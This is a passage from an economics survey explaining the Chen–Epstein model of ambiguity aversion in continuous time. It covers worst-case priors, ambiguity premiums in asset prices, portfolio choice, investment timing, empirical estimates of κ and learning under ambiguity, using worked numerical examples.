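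Relative risk aversion would have to be 22 instead of 2 for risk alone to produce the same total deduction. It would have to be this high only because volatility is low, which makes a deduction proportional to s² small compared with one proportional to |s|.

### A payoff that rises in both directions

A constant drift was enough to describe Q* for steady growth, but it is not enough for the payoff |W(1)|, the distance of W from zero after one year. Let κ = 0.5, and let the payoff's value be its lowest expected value.

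Suppose first that the decision maker considers only constant drifts between −0.5 and 0.5. With a constant drift m, W(1) is normal with mean m and variance 1, and the mean of |W(1)| is

2φ(m) + m(2Φ(m) − 1),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. This is lowest at m = 0, where it equals √(2/π), or about 0.798. A drift of 0.5 in either direction raises it to about 0.896.

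In the rectangular set, the drift may depend on the current value of W. Whether W is positive or negative, moving it further from zero tends to raise the payoff. This suggests that σ has the same sign as W, so that θ* = 0.5 sgn(W) and the worst-case drift, −0.5 sgn(W), always pushes W back towards zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that this guess is right for smooth payoffs that are symmetric about a centre and rise away from it. The payoff and the range of drifts are both symmetric, so the value at any date is the same for W = w and W = −w, and its slope at w = 0 is zero. At a positive w, the slope of the value is a positively weighted average of the payoff's slope over the paths that stay above zero until the end. The payoff rises with W on these paths, so σ is positive. The function |x| has a corner at zero, but the smooth function √(x² + ε) differs from it by at most √ε. The same prior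 is worst for every ε, so it is also worst for |W(1)|.

Graversen and Shiryaev (2000), in *An extension of P. Lévy's distributional properties*, studied a process with exactly this drift. Its distance from zero behaves like a Brownian motion with drift −κ that reflects whenever it reaches zero. They prove that this distance has the same distribution as the gap between a Brownian motion with drift κ and its own highest level so far. If we run the year backwards, the gap at the end becomes the highest level that a Brownian motion with drift −κ reaches during the year. This level exceeds y with probability

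Φ(−κ − y) + e^(−2κy) Φ(κ − y).

The mean of a quantity that is never negative is the integral of such probabilities over all y from zero upwards, which gives

φ(κ) − κΦ(−κ) + (2Φ(κ) − 1)/(2κ).

At κ = 0.5 this is about 0.581, which is 27% below the lowest mean with a constant drift.

The two figures differ because no constant drift pushes W towards zero from both sides. A drift of −0.5 brings W back when it is above zero but carries it further away when it is below. At the start W may go either way, so the worst constant drift is zero. If the decision maker sees W at 1 half a year later, the expected payoff is about 1.05 with no drift and about 0.85 with a drift of −0.5. Someone who considers only constant drifts would then switch from a drift of zero to one of −0.5, and could abandon an earlier plan, as with the bet on two matching coin flips. The rectangular set already contains a prior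 whose drift switches in this way, so the value at the start includes the effect of the switch.

For other payoffs, the worst drift can point the other way. Consider a bet that pays 1 if W(1) lies between −1 and 1. Its value falls as W moves away from zero, so the worst drift pushes W outwards. The bet is worth about 0.510 by the formula that Chen and colleagues derive for such bets. For the complementary bet, which pays 1 if W(1) lies outside this range, the worst drift pushes W inwards and the value is about 0.180. The two bets would be worth 0.683 and 0.317 under P, and 0.625 and 0.317 if the decision maker considered only constant drifts.

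The same switching occurs in long series of experiments. Chen and Epstein (2020), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Sets of Probability Measures*, consider outcomes with a known variance and a mean that can lie anywhere in an interval each time, regardless of earlier outcomes. In the classical theorem, a suitably scaled sum of outcomes approaches a normal distribution. With a rectangular set of priors, the highest expected value of a function of the sum instead approaches the solution of a BSDE. For a bet that the sum will fall in a given range, the mean that maximises the bet's expected value switches between the ends of the interval depending on the current sum, so the limit is not normal.

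The objection that nobody believes in a drift that reverses whenever W crosses zero is about whether the set should include such a prior, not about how θ* is chosen from the set.

### Would a single belief explain the same choices?

Suppose that one person has a set of priors and chooses the plan c, for which Q* is the worst prior. A second person has the same tastes but believes Q* and nothing else. For any other plan c′,

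V(c′) ≤ V^Q*(c′),

because V is the lowest utility over the set, while for c itself the two sides are equal. If c is the best plan that the second person can afford, then

V(c′) ≤ V^Q*(c′) ≤ V^Q*(c) = V(c)

for every affordable c′, so c is also the best plan for the first person. An economist who observes only this choice cannot tell the two apart.

Chen and Epstein accept that, in a market with one representative investor, the equilibrium would be the same if that investor simply held Q* as a belief. In the example of steady growth, such an investor is sure that consumption grows at 1.6%. Other economists had already tried to explain the high average return on shares by assuming that investors hold mistaken beliefs of this kind, so a reader may ask what the set of priors adds.

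Their main answer is that the two people behave differently at other exposures. In the ten-year example, a person with the whole set has utility 200 − 10|x|, while a person who believes the prior with θ = 0.2 has utility 200 − 10x. At x = 1 both have utility 190. At x = −1 the first still has 190, but the second has 210. So at x = 1 only the second person would pay to reverse their exposure.

The difference also matters for how economists measure risk aversion. They often judge which degrees of risk aversion are plausible from choices between hypothetical lotteries with known odds, then apply the same degrees to shares. Chen and Epstein object that this treats shares like those lotteries. A person may be wary of shares but comfortable with coin tosses, because only the shares are ambiguous.

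Chen and Epstein also prove a general result about the whole range of a person's choices. A person is probabilistically sophisticated if they rank plans only by the distributions of outcomes that some single probability measure implies. Such a person need not maximise expected utility. To keep attitudes to timing out of the comparison, Chen and Epstein consider only plans whose uncertainty is all resolved at a single instant. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a person with Chen–Epstein utility is probabilistically sophisticated about such plans only if the utility reduces to the single-prior case. In a model without time, some maxmin preferences with several priors are probabilistically sophisticated. To exclude them, Massimo Marinacci had to assume an event to which all the priors assign the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, but this assumption is unnecessary with a rectangular set.

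Chen and Epstein give two further replies. First, aversion to ambiguity plausibly matters in many settings, whereas a mistaken belief is always an ad hoc assumption. This has some force, because once κ is fixed the model determines Q* for every plan. But the economist still has to choose κ, and can choose it to fit the data. Second, a person with the wrong probabilities may suspect that they are wrong and look for decisions that hold up even so. This is a reason to consider several priors, but not yet a reason to decide by the worst one.

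### What κ measures

If we can tell people apart across settings, we can also ask when one is more averse to ambiguity than another. Chen and Epstein call an event unambiguous if it has the same probability under every prior. Under κ-ignorance, events that depend only on components of W with κ_i = 0 are unambiguous. A plan is unambiguous if its consumption depends only on unambiguous events.

Ann is more ambiguity averse than Bob if two conditions hold. First, every event that is unambiguous for Ann is also unambiguous for Bob. Second, if a plan is unambiguous for Ann and Bob prefers it to some other plan, then Ann also prefers it to that other plan.

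Theorem 4.3 applies this definition to people with Kreps–Porteus aggregators and κ-ignorance. If Ann and Bob have the same β, ρ and α, and each of Ann's κ_i is at least as large as Bob's, then Ann is more ambiguity averse. Let u be a plan that is unambiguous for Ann. Both people evaluate u under P with the same tastes, so it has the same utility for both. Any other plan c has a utility for Ann that is no higher than its utility for Bob, because her deduction for ambiguity is at least as large. If Bob prefers u to c, then

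V_Ann(u) = V_Bob(u) ≥ V_Bob(c) ≥ V_Ann(c),

so Ann prefers it as well.

The converse holds if at least one component of W is purely risky for Ann. Without such a component, her only unambiguous plans are those with certain consumption. Any extra caution she shows towards uncertain plans then counts as ambiguity aversion, even if it comes from a lower α.

The second half of the theorem concerns risk. If Ann and Bob have the same β and ρ, Ann is more risk averse when her α is no higher than Bob's and every component that is purely risky for Bob is purely risky for her. Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can be compared only one at a time. If Ann's α differs from Bob's, the definition does not rank their attitudes to ambiguity, because they disagree even about unambiguous plans.

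The parameters α and κ separate dislike of risk from dislike of ambiguity. But under the maxmin rule, an observer cannot tell from an agent's choices whether κ is large because the agent has little information or because the agent is cautious.

### Giving the best case some weight

One may object that this rule is too pessimistic because it ignores every prior but the worst. A common alternative, α-maxmin utility, also gives weight to the best prior. Since α already stands for something else here, let a be the weight on the worst case. The value of a payoff X, measured in units of utility, is then

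a · min over Q of E_Q[X] + (1 − a) · max over Q of E_Q[X].

Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Marinacci proposed this form in 2004 to distinguish the ambiguity a person perceives from their attitude to it. The set of priors describes the perceived ambiguity, and the weight a describes the attitude.

The formula leads to inconsistent choices over time even if the set is rectangular. *Dynamically Consistent α-Maxmin Expected Utility* (Beissner, Lin and Riedel, 2017) gives an example with two steps and a = ½. At every node, the chance of moving up can be anywhere from ¼ to ¾. After a first move up, the payoff X is 0 if the second move is up and 8 if it is down. After a first move down, X is 4 if the second move is up and 0 if it is down. The payoff Y is 4.1 after a first move up and 2.2 after a first move down, regardless of the second move.

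After a first move up, the expected value of X ranges from 2 to 6, so X is worth 4, while Y is worth 4.1. After a first move down, the expected value of X ranges from 1 to 3, so X is worth 2, while Y is worth 2.2. The person prefers Y in both cases. At the start, however, the expected value of X ranges from 1.25 to 5.25, and that of Y from 2.675 to 3.625. X is then worth 3.25 and Y is worth 3.15, so the person prefers X.

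The minimum and the maximum are each consistent on their own, but averaging them only once, at the start, creates an inconsistency. The lowest value of X is calculated with unfavourable odds at both steps, and the highest with favourable odds at both. A person who applies the rule again after the first step averages the two cases at that point too. Beissner and colleagues find the same kind of reversal in continuous time, with a Chen–Epstein set in which the drift may lie anywhere between −1 and 0.

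They restore consistency by applying the rule one step at a time. In the example, the values of X after the first step are 4 and 2, so at the start X is worth the average of 2.5 and 3.5, which is 3. The person now prefers Y at both dates. As the steps become shorter, this recursive value approaches the solution of

dY = [ a · max over θ of θσ + (1 − a) · min over θ of θσ ] dt + σ dW, with Y_T = X.

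The weight a may even vary with the date and the history. The drawback of consistency is that the overall weight on the worst prior now depends on the payoff. In the example, the recursive value of X is 3, which puts a weight of about 0.56 on the lowest expected value and 0.44 on the highest, whereas the weights for Y are still ½ each.

Under κ-ignorance, the term in brackets simplifies to

(2a − 1) κ|σ|.

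A person who gives weight a to the worst case therefore behaves like a maxmin decision maker with a smaller κ, if a is above ½. In the steady-growth example, a weight of ¾ reduces the deduction for ambiguity from 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points. At a = ½ the deduction disappears, and below ½ ambiguity makes a plan more attractive. If the interval for θ is not centred on zero, the same calculation leaves its midpoint unchanged and multiplies its width by 2a − 1.

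This partly answers the charge of excessive pessimism, because anyone who finds the maxmin rule too cautious can reach the same choices by narrowing the interval. It also limits how far the new parameter separates perception from attitude, a distinction that Beissner and colleagues say their model makes, as the static model does. A person with κ = 0.2 and a = 1 ranks all plans the same way as a person with κ = 0.4 and a = ¾. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know the range of drifts from some other source, as an experimenter does after telling the subject which compositions of an urn are possible.

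## What does the model predict for prices, portfolios and timing?

Investors who evaluate plans under the worst-case measure require extra return on assets that do badly under it. Chen and Epstein calculate this extra return in a market with one representative investor, who consumes everything the economy provides. They also consider how an investor chooses a portfolio when prices are given. Other economists have applied the same preferences to decisions about when to act, such as when to build a factory.

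### The market price of uncertainty

The state price p_t is the price today of one unit of consumption at date t in a particular history, divided by that history's probability under P. The representative investor is content to consume what the economy provides only if state prices are proportional to marginal utilities. With f(c, v) = u(c) − βv and u(c) = c^α/α, this makes p_t proportional to

e^(−βt) c_t^(α−1) z_t,

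where z is the density process of Q*. Consumption is expensive in bad histories for two reasons: the investor has little of it there, and Q* makes those histories more likely than P does.

Let consumption have a constant average growth rate μ and volatility s. A shock dW changes c^(α−1) by a proportion −(1−α)s dW. It changes z by a proportion −θ* dW, where θ* = κ sgn(s). The state price therefore responds to the shock by −η dW, with

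η = (1−α)s + κ sgn(s).

Economists usually call η the market price of risk. Chen and Epstein call it the market price of uncertainty, because it covers both risk and ambiguity. If an asset has an average return b and volatility s_i, and r is the risk-free rate, the absence of riskless profits requires

b − r = s_i η = (1−α) s_i s + κ s_i sgn(s).

The first term is the risk premium and the second is the ambiguity premium. With steady growth, Chen and Epstein obtain the same η for the Kreps–Porteus aggregator at any value of ρ, because wealth then has the same volatility as consumption.

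With a relative risk aversion 1−α of 2, consumption volatility of 2% and κ = 0.2, the market price of uncertainty is 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24. A claim to all future consumption has a volatility of 2%, so it earns a premium of 0.08% for risk and 0.4% for ambiguity. An asset that is perfectly correlated with consumption but has a volatility of 16% earns 0.64% for risk and 3.2% for ambiguity.

No asset can have a Sharpe ratio above η. Without ambiguity, a share index with a volatility of 16% could therefore earn at most 0.64% a year above the safe rate in this economy. This is the equity premium puzzle, which Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described in 1985. It arises because consumption is so smooth. Raising η to 0.24 without ambiguity would require a relative risk aversion of 12.

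The risk premium on the consumption claim is proportional to the square of volatility, s, and the ambiguity premium is proportional to s itself, as with the corresponding deductions from utility. If s falls from 2% to 1%, the risk premium falls from 0.08% to 0.02%, but the ambiguity premium falls only from 0.4% to 0.2%. Halving s halves the amount of risk. It also halves the price per unit of risk, because marginal utility varies less when consumption varies less. The price per unit of ambiguity stays at κ, because the worst prior lowers the drift by κ per unit of volatility at any level of volatility.

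These premiums are averages under P. Under Q*, the asset with a volatility of 16% earns only the risk premium, 0.64% above the safe rate. Long-run average returns therefore include the ambiguity premium only to the extent that true expected returns are higher than in the worst case. Chen and Epstein assume that P is the true measure when they relate the model to data.

### Which assets earn the premium?

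With several sources of uncertainty, two assets can be equally risky and still earn different returns. Suppose consumption has a volatility of 1.4% with respect to each of two components of W, and only the second is ambiguous, with κ = 0.2. An asset with a volatility of 16% that depends only on the first component earns about 0.45% above the safe rate. An asset with the same volatility that depends only on the second earns that 0.45% plus an ambiguity premium of 3.2%. Both have the same covariance with consumption, so a model with risk alone would predict the same return for both. An asset that moves against the ambiguous component has a negative ambiguity premium, because it does well under Q*.

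Chen and Epstein suggest that the same mechanism may help explain why investors in many countries hold few foreign securities. If foreign securities are more ambiguous to them than domestic ones, a portfolio that looks too cautious when judged by risk alone may suit them. Epstein and Jianjun Miao developed this idea in a separate model.

Ambiguity about future consumption growth can create a premium even if current consumption is unambiguous. Suppose one shock drives consumption now and another drives its future growth rate, and only the second is ambiguous. With α = ρ and a single prior, an asset that responds only to the second shock earns no premium, because its return is unrelated to current consumption. Under κ-ignorance, it earns a premium of κ times its volatility if good news about growth raises both utility and the asset's price. With κ = 0.2 and a volatility of 16%, the premium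 is 3.2%.

Chen and Epstein point out that this premium can be large even when the growth rate barely moves, because it depends only on the sign of utility's response to news. If that sign changes, the premium jumps, although every underlying process is continuous. This dependence on sign alone helps κ-ignorance produce large premiums from smooth data, but it is also questionable, because negligible shocks to growth can have the same price as serious ones.

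When the response is exactly zero, every permitted θ is a worst case, and each supports a different market price. Epstein and Wang found this indeterminacy in discrete time.

### The risk-free rate

The drift of the state price gives the risk-free rate. With steady growth and the Kreps–Porteus aggregator,

r = β + (1−ρ)(μ − κ|s|) − ½(1−α)(2−ρ)s².

People who expect to be richer later want to borrow, which raises the interest rate. Ambiguity lowers the rate because the representative investor plans as though consumption will grow at μ − κ|s| and so has less reason to borrow. The reduction is (1−ρ)κ|s|, which is larger when the investor is less willing to shift consumption between dates.

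With μ = 2%, β = 1% and α = ρ = −1, the risk-free rate is 4.88% without ambiguity and 4.08% with κ = 0.2. Raising risk aversion to 12 instead, with α = ρ, would give the same η but a risk-free rate of almost 22%, because the investor would also be very unwilling to accept uneven consumption. Kreps–Porteus preferences avoid this by leaving ρ at −1, which gives a rate of about 4.3%, but they still need a risk aversion of 12 to match the premium that the model with ambiguity produces with a risk aversion of 2.

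### How much of a risky asset to hold

Now consider an investor who can divide wealth between a safe asset and one risky asset, both with constant average returns and volatility. Let x be the share of wealth in the risky asset, with a negative x for a short position. Wealth then has a volatility of |x|s_i. The best x maximises the growth rate of wealth after deductions for risk and ambiguity, which, apart from what the investor spends, is

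r + x s_i η − ½(1−α)x²s_i² − κ|x|s_i.

If η is greater than κ, the solution is

x = (η − κ) / ((1−α)s_i).

With a market price of risk of 0.4, volatility of 16% and risk aversion of 2, an investor who perceives no ambiguity borrows to hold 125% of wealth in the asset. The share falls to 62.5% at κ = 0.2 and is zero once κ reaches 0.4.

The holding stays at zero for any larger κ because utility has a kink at a safe position. Per unit of wealth invested, the first small purchase adds s_iη to the average return, but the ambiguity deduction takes away κs_i, which is more. Selling short is worse, because the investor gives up the excess return and still bears the ambiguity. With κ = 0.4, the investor holds none of the asset as long as its average excess return is between −6.4% and 6.4%. An investor with a single prior would take at least a small position whenever the excess return was not zero.

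The same formula confirms the equilibrium in the earlier example. The market price was 0.24 and the consumption claim had a volatility of 2%, so the representative investor chooses x = (0.24 − 0.2)/(2 × 0.02) = 1 and holds exactly the existing wealth.

Ambiguity also changes the mix of risky assets an investor holds. Suppose two independent assets both have a volatility of 16%, with market prices of risk of 0.4 and 0.3. Without ambiguity, an investor holds them in a ratio of 4 to 3, whatever their risk aversion. Setting κ = 0.2 for each asset reduces the market prices of risk to 0.2 and 0.1, so the ratio becomes 2 to 1. Chen and Epstein show that investors with different risk aversion can therefore use the same fund of risky assets only if they have the same κ. They also note that the best portfolio generally does not minimise variance for its average return under P.

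We cannot infer an investor's κ from a single portfolio. In the first example, an investor with a risk aversion of 4 and no ambiguity would also hold 62.5%. The two investors differ in how they respond to changes in the market price of risk. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the ambiguity-averse investor sells everything, while the more risk-averse investor keeps about 31%. If it rises to 0.5, the ambiguity-averse investor holds about 94% and the more risk-averse investor about 78%.

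### Smooth ambiguity and short time steps

Some other models of ambiguity do not easily produce any premium in continuous time. In the smooth ambiguity model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005), the decision maker assigns probabilities to the possible laws and calculates expected utility under each. A concave function then gives extra weight to the laws with low expected utility, much as a risk-averse person gives extra weight to bad outcomes under a single law.

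Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, examine what happens to this extra weight as decisions become more frequent. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility knows that consumption will grow at either 1% or 3% a year, and thinks the two equally likely. Leaving risk aside, and with g for the growth rate and h for ambiguity aversion, a common form of the model values growth over a step of length Δ at

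−(1/(hΔ)) log E[exp(−hΔg)]

per year. With h = 50 and steps of one year, this is 1.76%, a deduction of 0.24 percentage points from the average of 2%. With monthly steps the deduction is about 0.02 points, and with daily steps about 0.001.

The deduction vanishes because the two laws hardly differ over a short step. Their expected utilities differ by only 0.02Δ, and a smooth function is nearly linear over such a small range. The total effect over many steps therefore vanishes too, but the effect of risk remains because the variance of a shock is proportional to Δ. Costis Skiadas concluded in 2013 that smooth ambiguity aversion disappears in the Brownian limit, and Hansen and Miao reproduce this result when they hold h fixed.

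Hansen and Miao then let ambiguity aversion, h, grow in proportion to 1/Δ. With h = 50/Δ, the deduction is 0.24 points for every step length, so it remains in the continuous-time limit. They see little reason to keep h fixed, and compare rescaling it with rescaling a discount factor. An annual discount factor of 0.95 becomes about 0.9999 per day, but this doesn't mean that people who make daily decisions are perfectly patient.

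The comparison justifies measuring ambiguity aversion as a rate, although this makes estimates harder to reuse. Economists who estimate risk aversion with annual data can use the same figure in a monthly model, but they can't do this with h. Hansen and Miao accept that there is no perfect way to carry h from one step length to another. The maxmin rule avoids this problem because the lowest value of Δg is always Δ times the lowest value of g.

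The two models converge as smooth ambiguity aversion becomes very large. With the same 1/Δ scaling, raising the coefficient from 50 to 200 reduces the value of growth in the example to 1.34%, and raising it to 1,000 reduces the value to 1.07%. The limit is 1%, the lowest of the possible growth rates. Hansen and Miao show that under these conditions the equation for utility approaches the Chen–Epstein form, provided the possible drifts lie in a bounded set. If a person's beliefs about growth follow a normal distribution, there is no lowest drift, and the deduction grows without limit as h rises.

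### When ambiguity delays investment

A firm that can choose when to act has an option, because it can wait and act only if conditions turn out well. When the odds are known, greater risk makes waiting more attractive, because the firm gains from better outcomes and avoids worse ones by not acting. Ambiguity instead lowers the value of the option, but its effect on timing depends on what the firm faces after it acts.

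Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2007, study a firm with a patent. The firm can use the patent only by building a factory, and it cannot recover the cost I afterwards. Profits y follow

dy = μy dt + sy dW.

The firm is risk neutral, discounts at the rate β and has κ-ignorance about W. Higher profits are good for it both before and after it builds, so the worst drift is always μ − κs. If m is the drift the firm uses and the patent never expires, a finished factory is worth y/(β − m). The firm should build when this value reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ is the positive solution of

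½s²γ(γ − 1) + mγ = β.

If β = 8%, μ = 2% and s = 20%, then without ambiguity m = 2% and γ = 2. The firm builds when the factory is worth twice its cost, which happens when annual profits reach 12% of the cost. With κ = 0.2, m falls to −2% and γ rises to about 3.24. The factory now needs to be worth only 1.45 times its cost, but the firm values each pound of current profit less, so it waits until annual profits reach 14.5% of the cost.

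Ambiguity reduces the value of the finished factory more than the value of the unused patent, because a firm that holds an unused patent can choose never to build. Nishimura and Ozaki conclude that ambiguity and risk both delay investment, but that risk raises the value of the opportunity while ambiguity lowers it. In the example, if current profits are 6% of the cost of building and there is no ambiguity, the patent is worth 25% of that cost. Raising the volatility s to 30% increases this to about 33%, whereas introducing ambiguity of κ = 0.2 at the original volatility reduces it to about 3%.

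### When ambiguity hastens it

The result reverses if the ambiguity ends when the firm acts. Suppose that the firm sells the factory as soon as it is built, to buyers who are sure that profits will grow by 2% a year on average and pay y/0.06 for it. The firm still fears that profits will decline while it waits, but no longer cares what happens after the sale. It now builds when the sale price reaches 1.45 times the cost, so κ = 0.2 lowers the required profits from 12% of the cost to 8.7%, whereas it raised them to 14.5% when the firm kept the factory.

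*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004; journal version 2011) explains the difference in a general discrete-time model. If acting resolves all uncertainty, a larger set of priors lowers the value of waiting but not the value of acting, so the decision maker acts sooner. If the result of acting is ambiguous too, both values fall, and either may fall by more.

One of their examples has only three dates. An investor can pay 145 to receive a project's value at the time of payment. That value is now 100 and will rise or fall by half at each of the next two dates. The discount factor is 0.2 per period. After one rise, the project is worth 150, so investing at once yields 5. Waiting yields 80 if the value rises again and nothing otherwise. If the probability of a rise is ½, waiting is worth 0.2 × ½ × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. If the probability may be either ½ or ¼, waiting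 is worth only 4 in the worst case, so the investor invests at once.

Miao and Wang also apply their rule to firms that may leave an industry. A firm that is losing money may stay because business could recover. Ambiguity about future profits makes staying less attractive, so the firm leaves earlier if it knows what it will receive on closing. Ambiguity about the closing value alone makes it stay longer. Miao and Wang suggest that ambiguity about demand may help explain why many information technology firms closed quickly in the early 2000s, when a model with risk alone predicts that they would have stayed open. They do not measure how ambiguous those firms found their prospects, so the example only illustrates the model.

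In the investment examples, waiting has no value if the investor is completely ignorant of the odds. The investor then follows the textbook rule and invests as soon as the project's worst-case value covers its cost. In the patent example, the firm's rule approaches this one as κ grows. At κ = 1, the firm builds when the factory's worst-case value is only 1.11 times its cost.

### When the worst case changes direction

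The worst-case drift can change over time, unlike in the patent example, where the same low drift was the worst both before and after the firm built. For example, suppose a right to sell a share for 100 becomes valid only once the share price, now 80, has reached 100. The holder wants the price to rise until then, so the worst drift is the lowest one, but afterwards wants it to fall, so the worst drift becomes the highest.

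Suppose the share pays no dividends, the discount rate is 8%, the volatility is 20%, and the drift can lie anywhere between −2% and 6%. If the right never expires, it is worth about 4.8 to a risk-neutral holder under the prior whose drift switches from −2% to 6% when the price reaches 100, compared with at least 7.5 under any constant drift in this range.

Exercising an option can cause the same switch. A power company that burns gas fears a rising gas price, but after it exercises an option to buy a gas field much larger than it needs, it will fear a falling price. A rectangular set contains priors whose drift changes at whatever moment the company chooses to act, so the company can compare buying now with waiting and will still want to follow its plan later. In 2009 Frank Riedel developed the general theory of such stopping problems with several priors in discrete time, and in 2013 Xue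 Cheng and Riedel extended it to continuous time.

### Estimates from market data

Economists have mostly chosen a value for κ, or for a similar parameter, and checked whether the model can reproduce the data. Jeong, Kim and Park (2015) made the main attempt to estimate the Chen–Epstein model directly, in *Does ambiguity matter?*. They estimate relative risk aversion at about 1 to 8 when the model allows for ambiguity, and at 7.4 to 15 when it does not. In their estimates, ambiguity is statistically significant and accounts for up to 45% of the average equity premium.

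An earlier draft, *Does Ambiguity Matter?* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2009), describes the method in detail and reports somewhat different estimates. It uses daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1960 to 2006, monthly data on consumption and quarterly data on labour income. The model's premium for holding shares includes a risk term proportional to the square of the market's volatility and an ambiguity term equal to κ times the volatility. Because volatility changes over time, the two terms can in principle be estimated separately.

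If the parameters are right, subtracting the safe rate and the predicted premium from the return should leave only noise. The strength of this noise varies over time, so the three economists measure it over periods of equal accumulated variance instead of equal calendar length. These periods last longer when the market is calm. The noise over these periods should follow a normal distribution, so they choose the parameters that bring the observed distribution closest to it. The method does not require a model of how the market's volatility changes.

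With financial wealth alone, the standard model without ambiguity, in which α = ρ, requires a relative risk aversion of about 258. Kreps–Porteus preferences reduce this to 4.6, and adding ambiguity reduces it further to 1.4, with κ at about 0.36. When wealth in the draft also includes future labour income, risk aversion is between about 7 and 14 without ambiguity and between 2 and 5 with it, while the estimate of κ hardly changes.

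The standard error of κ is about 0.13, so values from roughly 0.1 to 0.6 are consistent with the data. For shares with a volatility of 16%, this range corresponds to an ambiguity premium of about 1.5% to 10% a year. If the average equity premium were 6%, the published upper figure of 45% would imply a κ of about 0.17 at the same volatility, less than half the draft's estimate.

The method holds κ constant and attributes to ambiguity any part of the premium that is proportional to volatility, even if that part has another cause. In the draft, adding ambiguity improved the fit only a little, reducing the measure of distance from the normal distribution from 0.034 to 0.031. The willingness to shift consumption between dates was hard to estimate in both versions.

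Estimates of smooth ambiguity models also reduce the role of risk aversion. In *Does Smooth Ambiguity Matter for Asset Pricing?*, Gallant, Jahan-Parvar and Liu (2018) use annual data on consumption and the stock market to estimate three models in which investors must infer the average growth rate. Their Bayesian estimates centre on values between 0.8 and 5 for risk aversion and between 6.9 and 23.5 for ambiguity aversion. The two models that combine ambiguity with changing volatility fit better than a leading rival without ambiguity, in which small but persistent changes in growth drive share prices. The ambiguity aversion figures are not estimates of κ, and by Hansen and Miao's argument about step length, they may apply only to annual decisions.

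Brenner and Izhakian (2018) find that ambiguity, on average, raises expected returns significantly, but that the premium also depends on how likely investors think favourable returns are. In the steady-growth model with κ-ignorance, by contrast, it depends only on κ and the asset's exposure to each shock.

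## Can the decision maker learn, and how large should the set be?

The predictions for prices and portfolios depend on κ, and a critic can object that the theory does not fix the value of such a central parameter. The critic can also argue that κ should fall to zero over time, because an investor who watches the market for long enough will learn the odds.

The general model allows for learning, because Θ_t can narrow, widen or shift as evidence comes in. But Chen and Epstein gave no rule for how the set should change, writing that they had no "compelling structure" to offer. In their main examples, κ-ignorance and IID ambiguity, Θ_t never changes. They pointed out in their defence that Savage's theory is no more specific, since it requires a person to have a prior without saying which one.

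This defence overlooks that the range the modeller chooses at the start never changes under IID ambiguity, whereas a Bayesian's prior usually matters less and less as data accumulate. A Bayesian who tosses one coin repeatedly will usually end up with an estimate close to the observed share of heads, even if the prior was a poor choice.

### One urn or many?

Chen and Epstein reply to the critic that learning removes ambiguity only in some environments. Someone who draws repeatedly from one Ellsberg urn, with replacement, will eventually learn its composition. But Chen and Epstein compare IID ambiguity to a sequence of different urns, where earlier draws give no firm information about the next urn, so the person has already learned all they can.

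Choices can reveal which environment a person has in mind. Epstein and Schneider, in their paper on indistinguishable experiments, consider bets on the order of results in two coin tosses. Suppose that the chance of heads, p, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If both tosses use the same coin, heads then tails and tails then heads each have probability p(1 − p). A bet on just one order is worth 0.24, and so is a bet that pays half as much but pays on both orders.

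If the coins may differ, the rectangular set applies. A bet on heads followed by tails is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and so is a bet on tails followed by heads, but the third bet is worth 0.2. A person who is indifferent between the first two bets but strictly prefers the third therefore doubts that the coins are identical. A person with a single prior under which the tosses are independent and identically distributed would not have this preference.

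### What the long run looks like

A person with such a single prior is certain, by the law of large numbers, that the share of heads will converge to the chance of heads on one toss. Epstein and Schneider prove a weaker law for the rectangular set. If the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 at every toss, then under every prior the long-run share of heads is certain to stay within these limits, though it may keep moving between them forever. The limits cannot be narrowed, because the share converges to 0.4 under one prior and to 0.6 under another.

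The proof uses events that more heads can only make more likely, such as the event that the long-run share of heads is at least 0.4. Because the set is rectangular, working backwards shows that the lowest probability of such an event comes from choosing the lowest chance of heads at each toss separately. The worst prior therefore describes an ordinary coin with a 0.4 chance of heads, to which the classical law applies. The same argument with a chance of 0.6 gives the upper limit.

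The counterpart for κ-ignorance takes one line. Under the prior with density generator θ,

W_t / t = W_t^Q / t − (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ θ_s ds.

The first term on the right tends to zero, and the second always lies between −κ and κ. So the average rate of change of W ends up in this range but need not converge.

The theorem shows that lasting ambiguity is coherent, but not that it is reasonable. Someone with these beliefs who sees a million tosses with almost exactly half heads still allows for a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 on the next toss. Epstein and Schneider also caution against reading the theorem as a claim about betting. Nobody observes an infinite sequence, so no bet on its long-run average can pay out.

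### Discarding theories that fit badly

Most real environments probably have some features that stay the same and others that keep changing. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, modelled this case with three urns, each holding five black or white balls. One of the five, the coin ball, gets its colour from the toss of a fair coin that the person cannot see.

- In the risky urn, two of the other balls are black and two are white.
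- In the ambiguous urn, at least one of the other balls is black and at least one is white, but the person knows nothing more. The urn stays the same from draw to draw.
- In the changing urn, the coin ball stays the same, but before every draw a new administrator replaces the other four balls, again with at least one of each colour.

Before the first draw, black has probability 0.5 in the risky urn and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 in the ambiguous and changing urns. After one black ball from each, a bet that the next ball is black is worth about 0.333 with the ambiguous urn and 0.314 with the changing one, because the first draw is better evidence about the next when the urn has not changed.

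The model separates the features the person tries to learn about from those they do not. A set of priors covers the fixed features, such as the colour of the coin ball. A set of likelihoods covers the changing ones, and any of these likelihoods may apply to any draw. A theory of the past consists of one prior and a sequence of likelihoods, one for each draw so far. The person calculates the probability of the observed draws under each theory, divides it by their probability under the best-fitting theory, and discards the theory if the ratio is below some cutoff between 0 and 1. The person then applies Bayes' rule to the remaining theories. The person repeats the test after every draw, so a discarded theory can return. To form beliefs about the next draw, the person combines the remaining beliefs about the fixed features with every likelihood in the set.

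This gives a set of one-step-ahead conditionals after each history, and together these sets determine a rectangular set of priors. The decision maker therefore learns and remains dynamically consistent.

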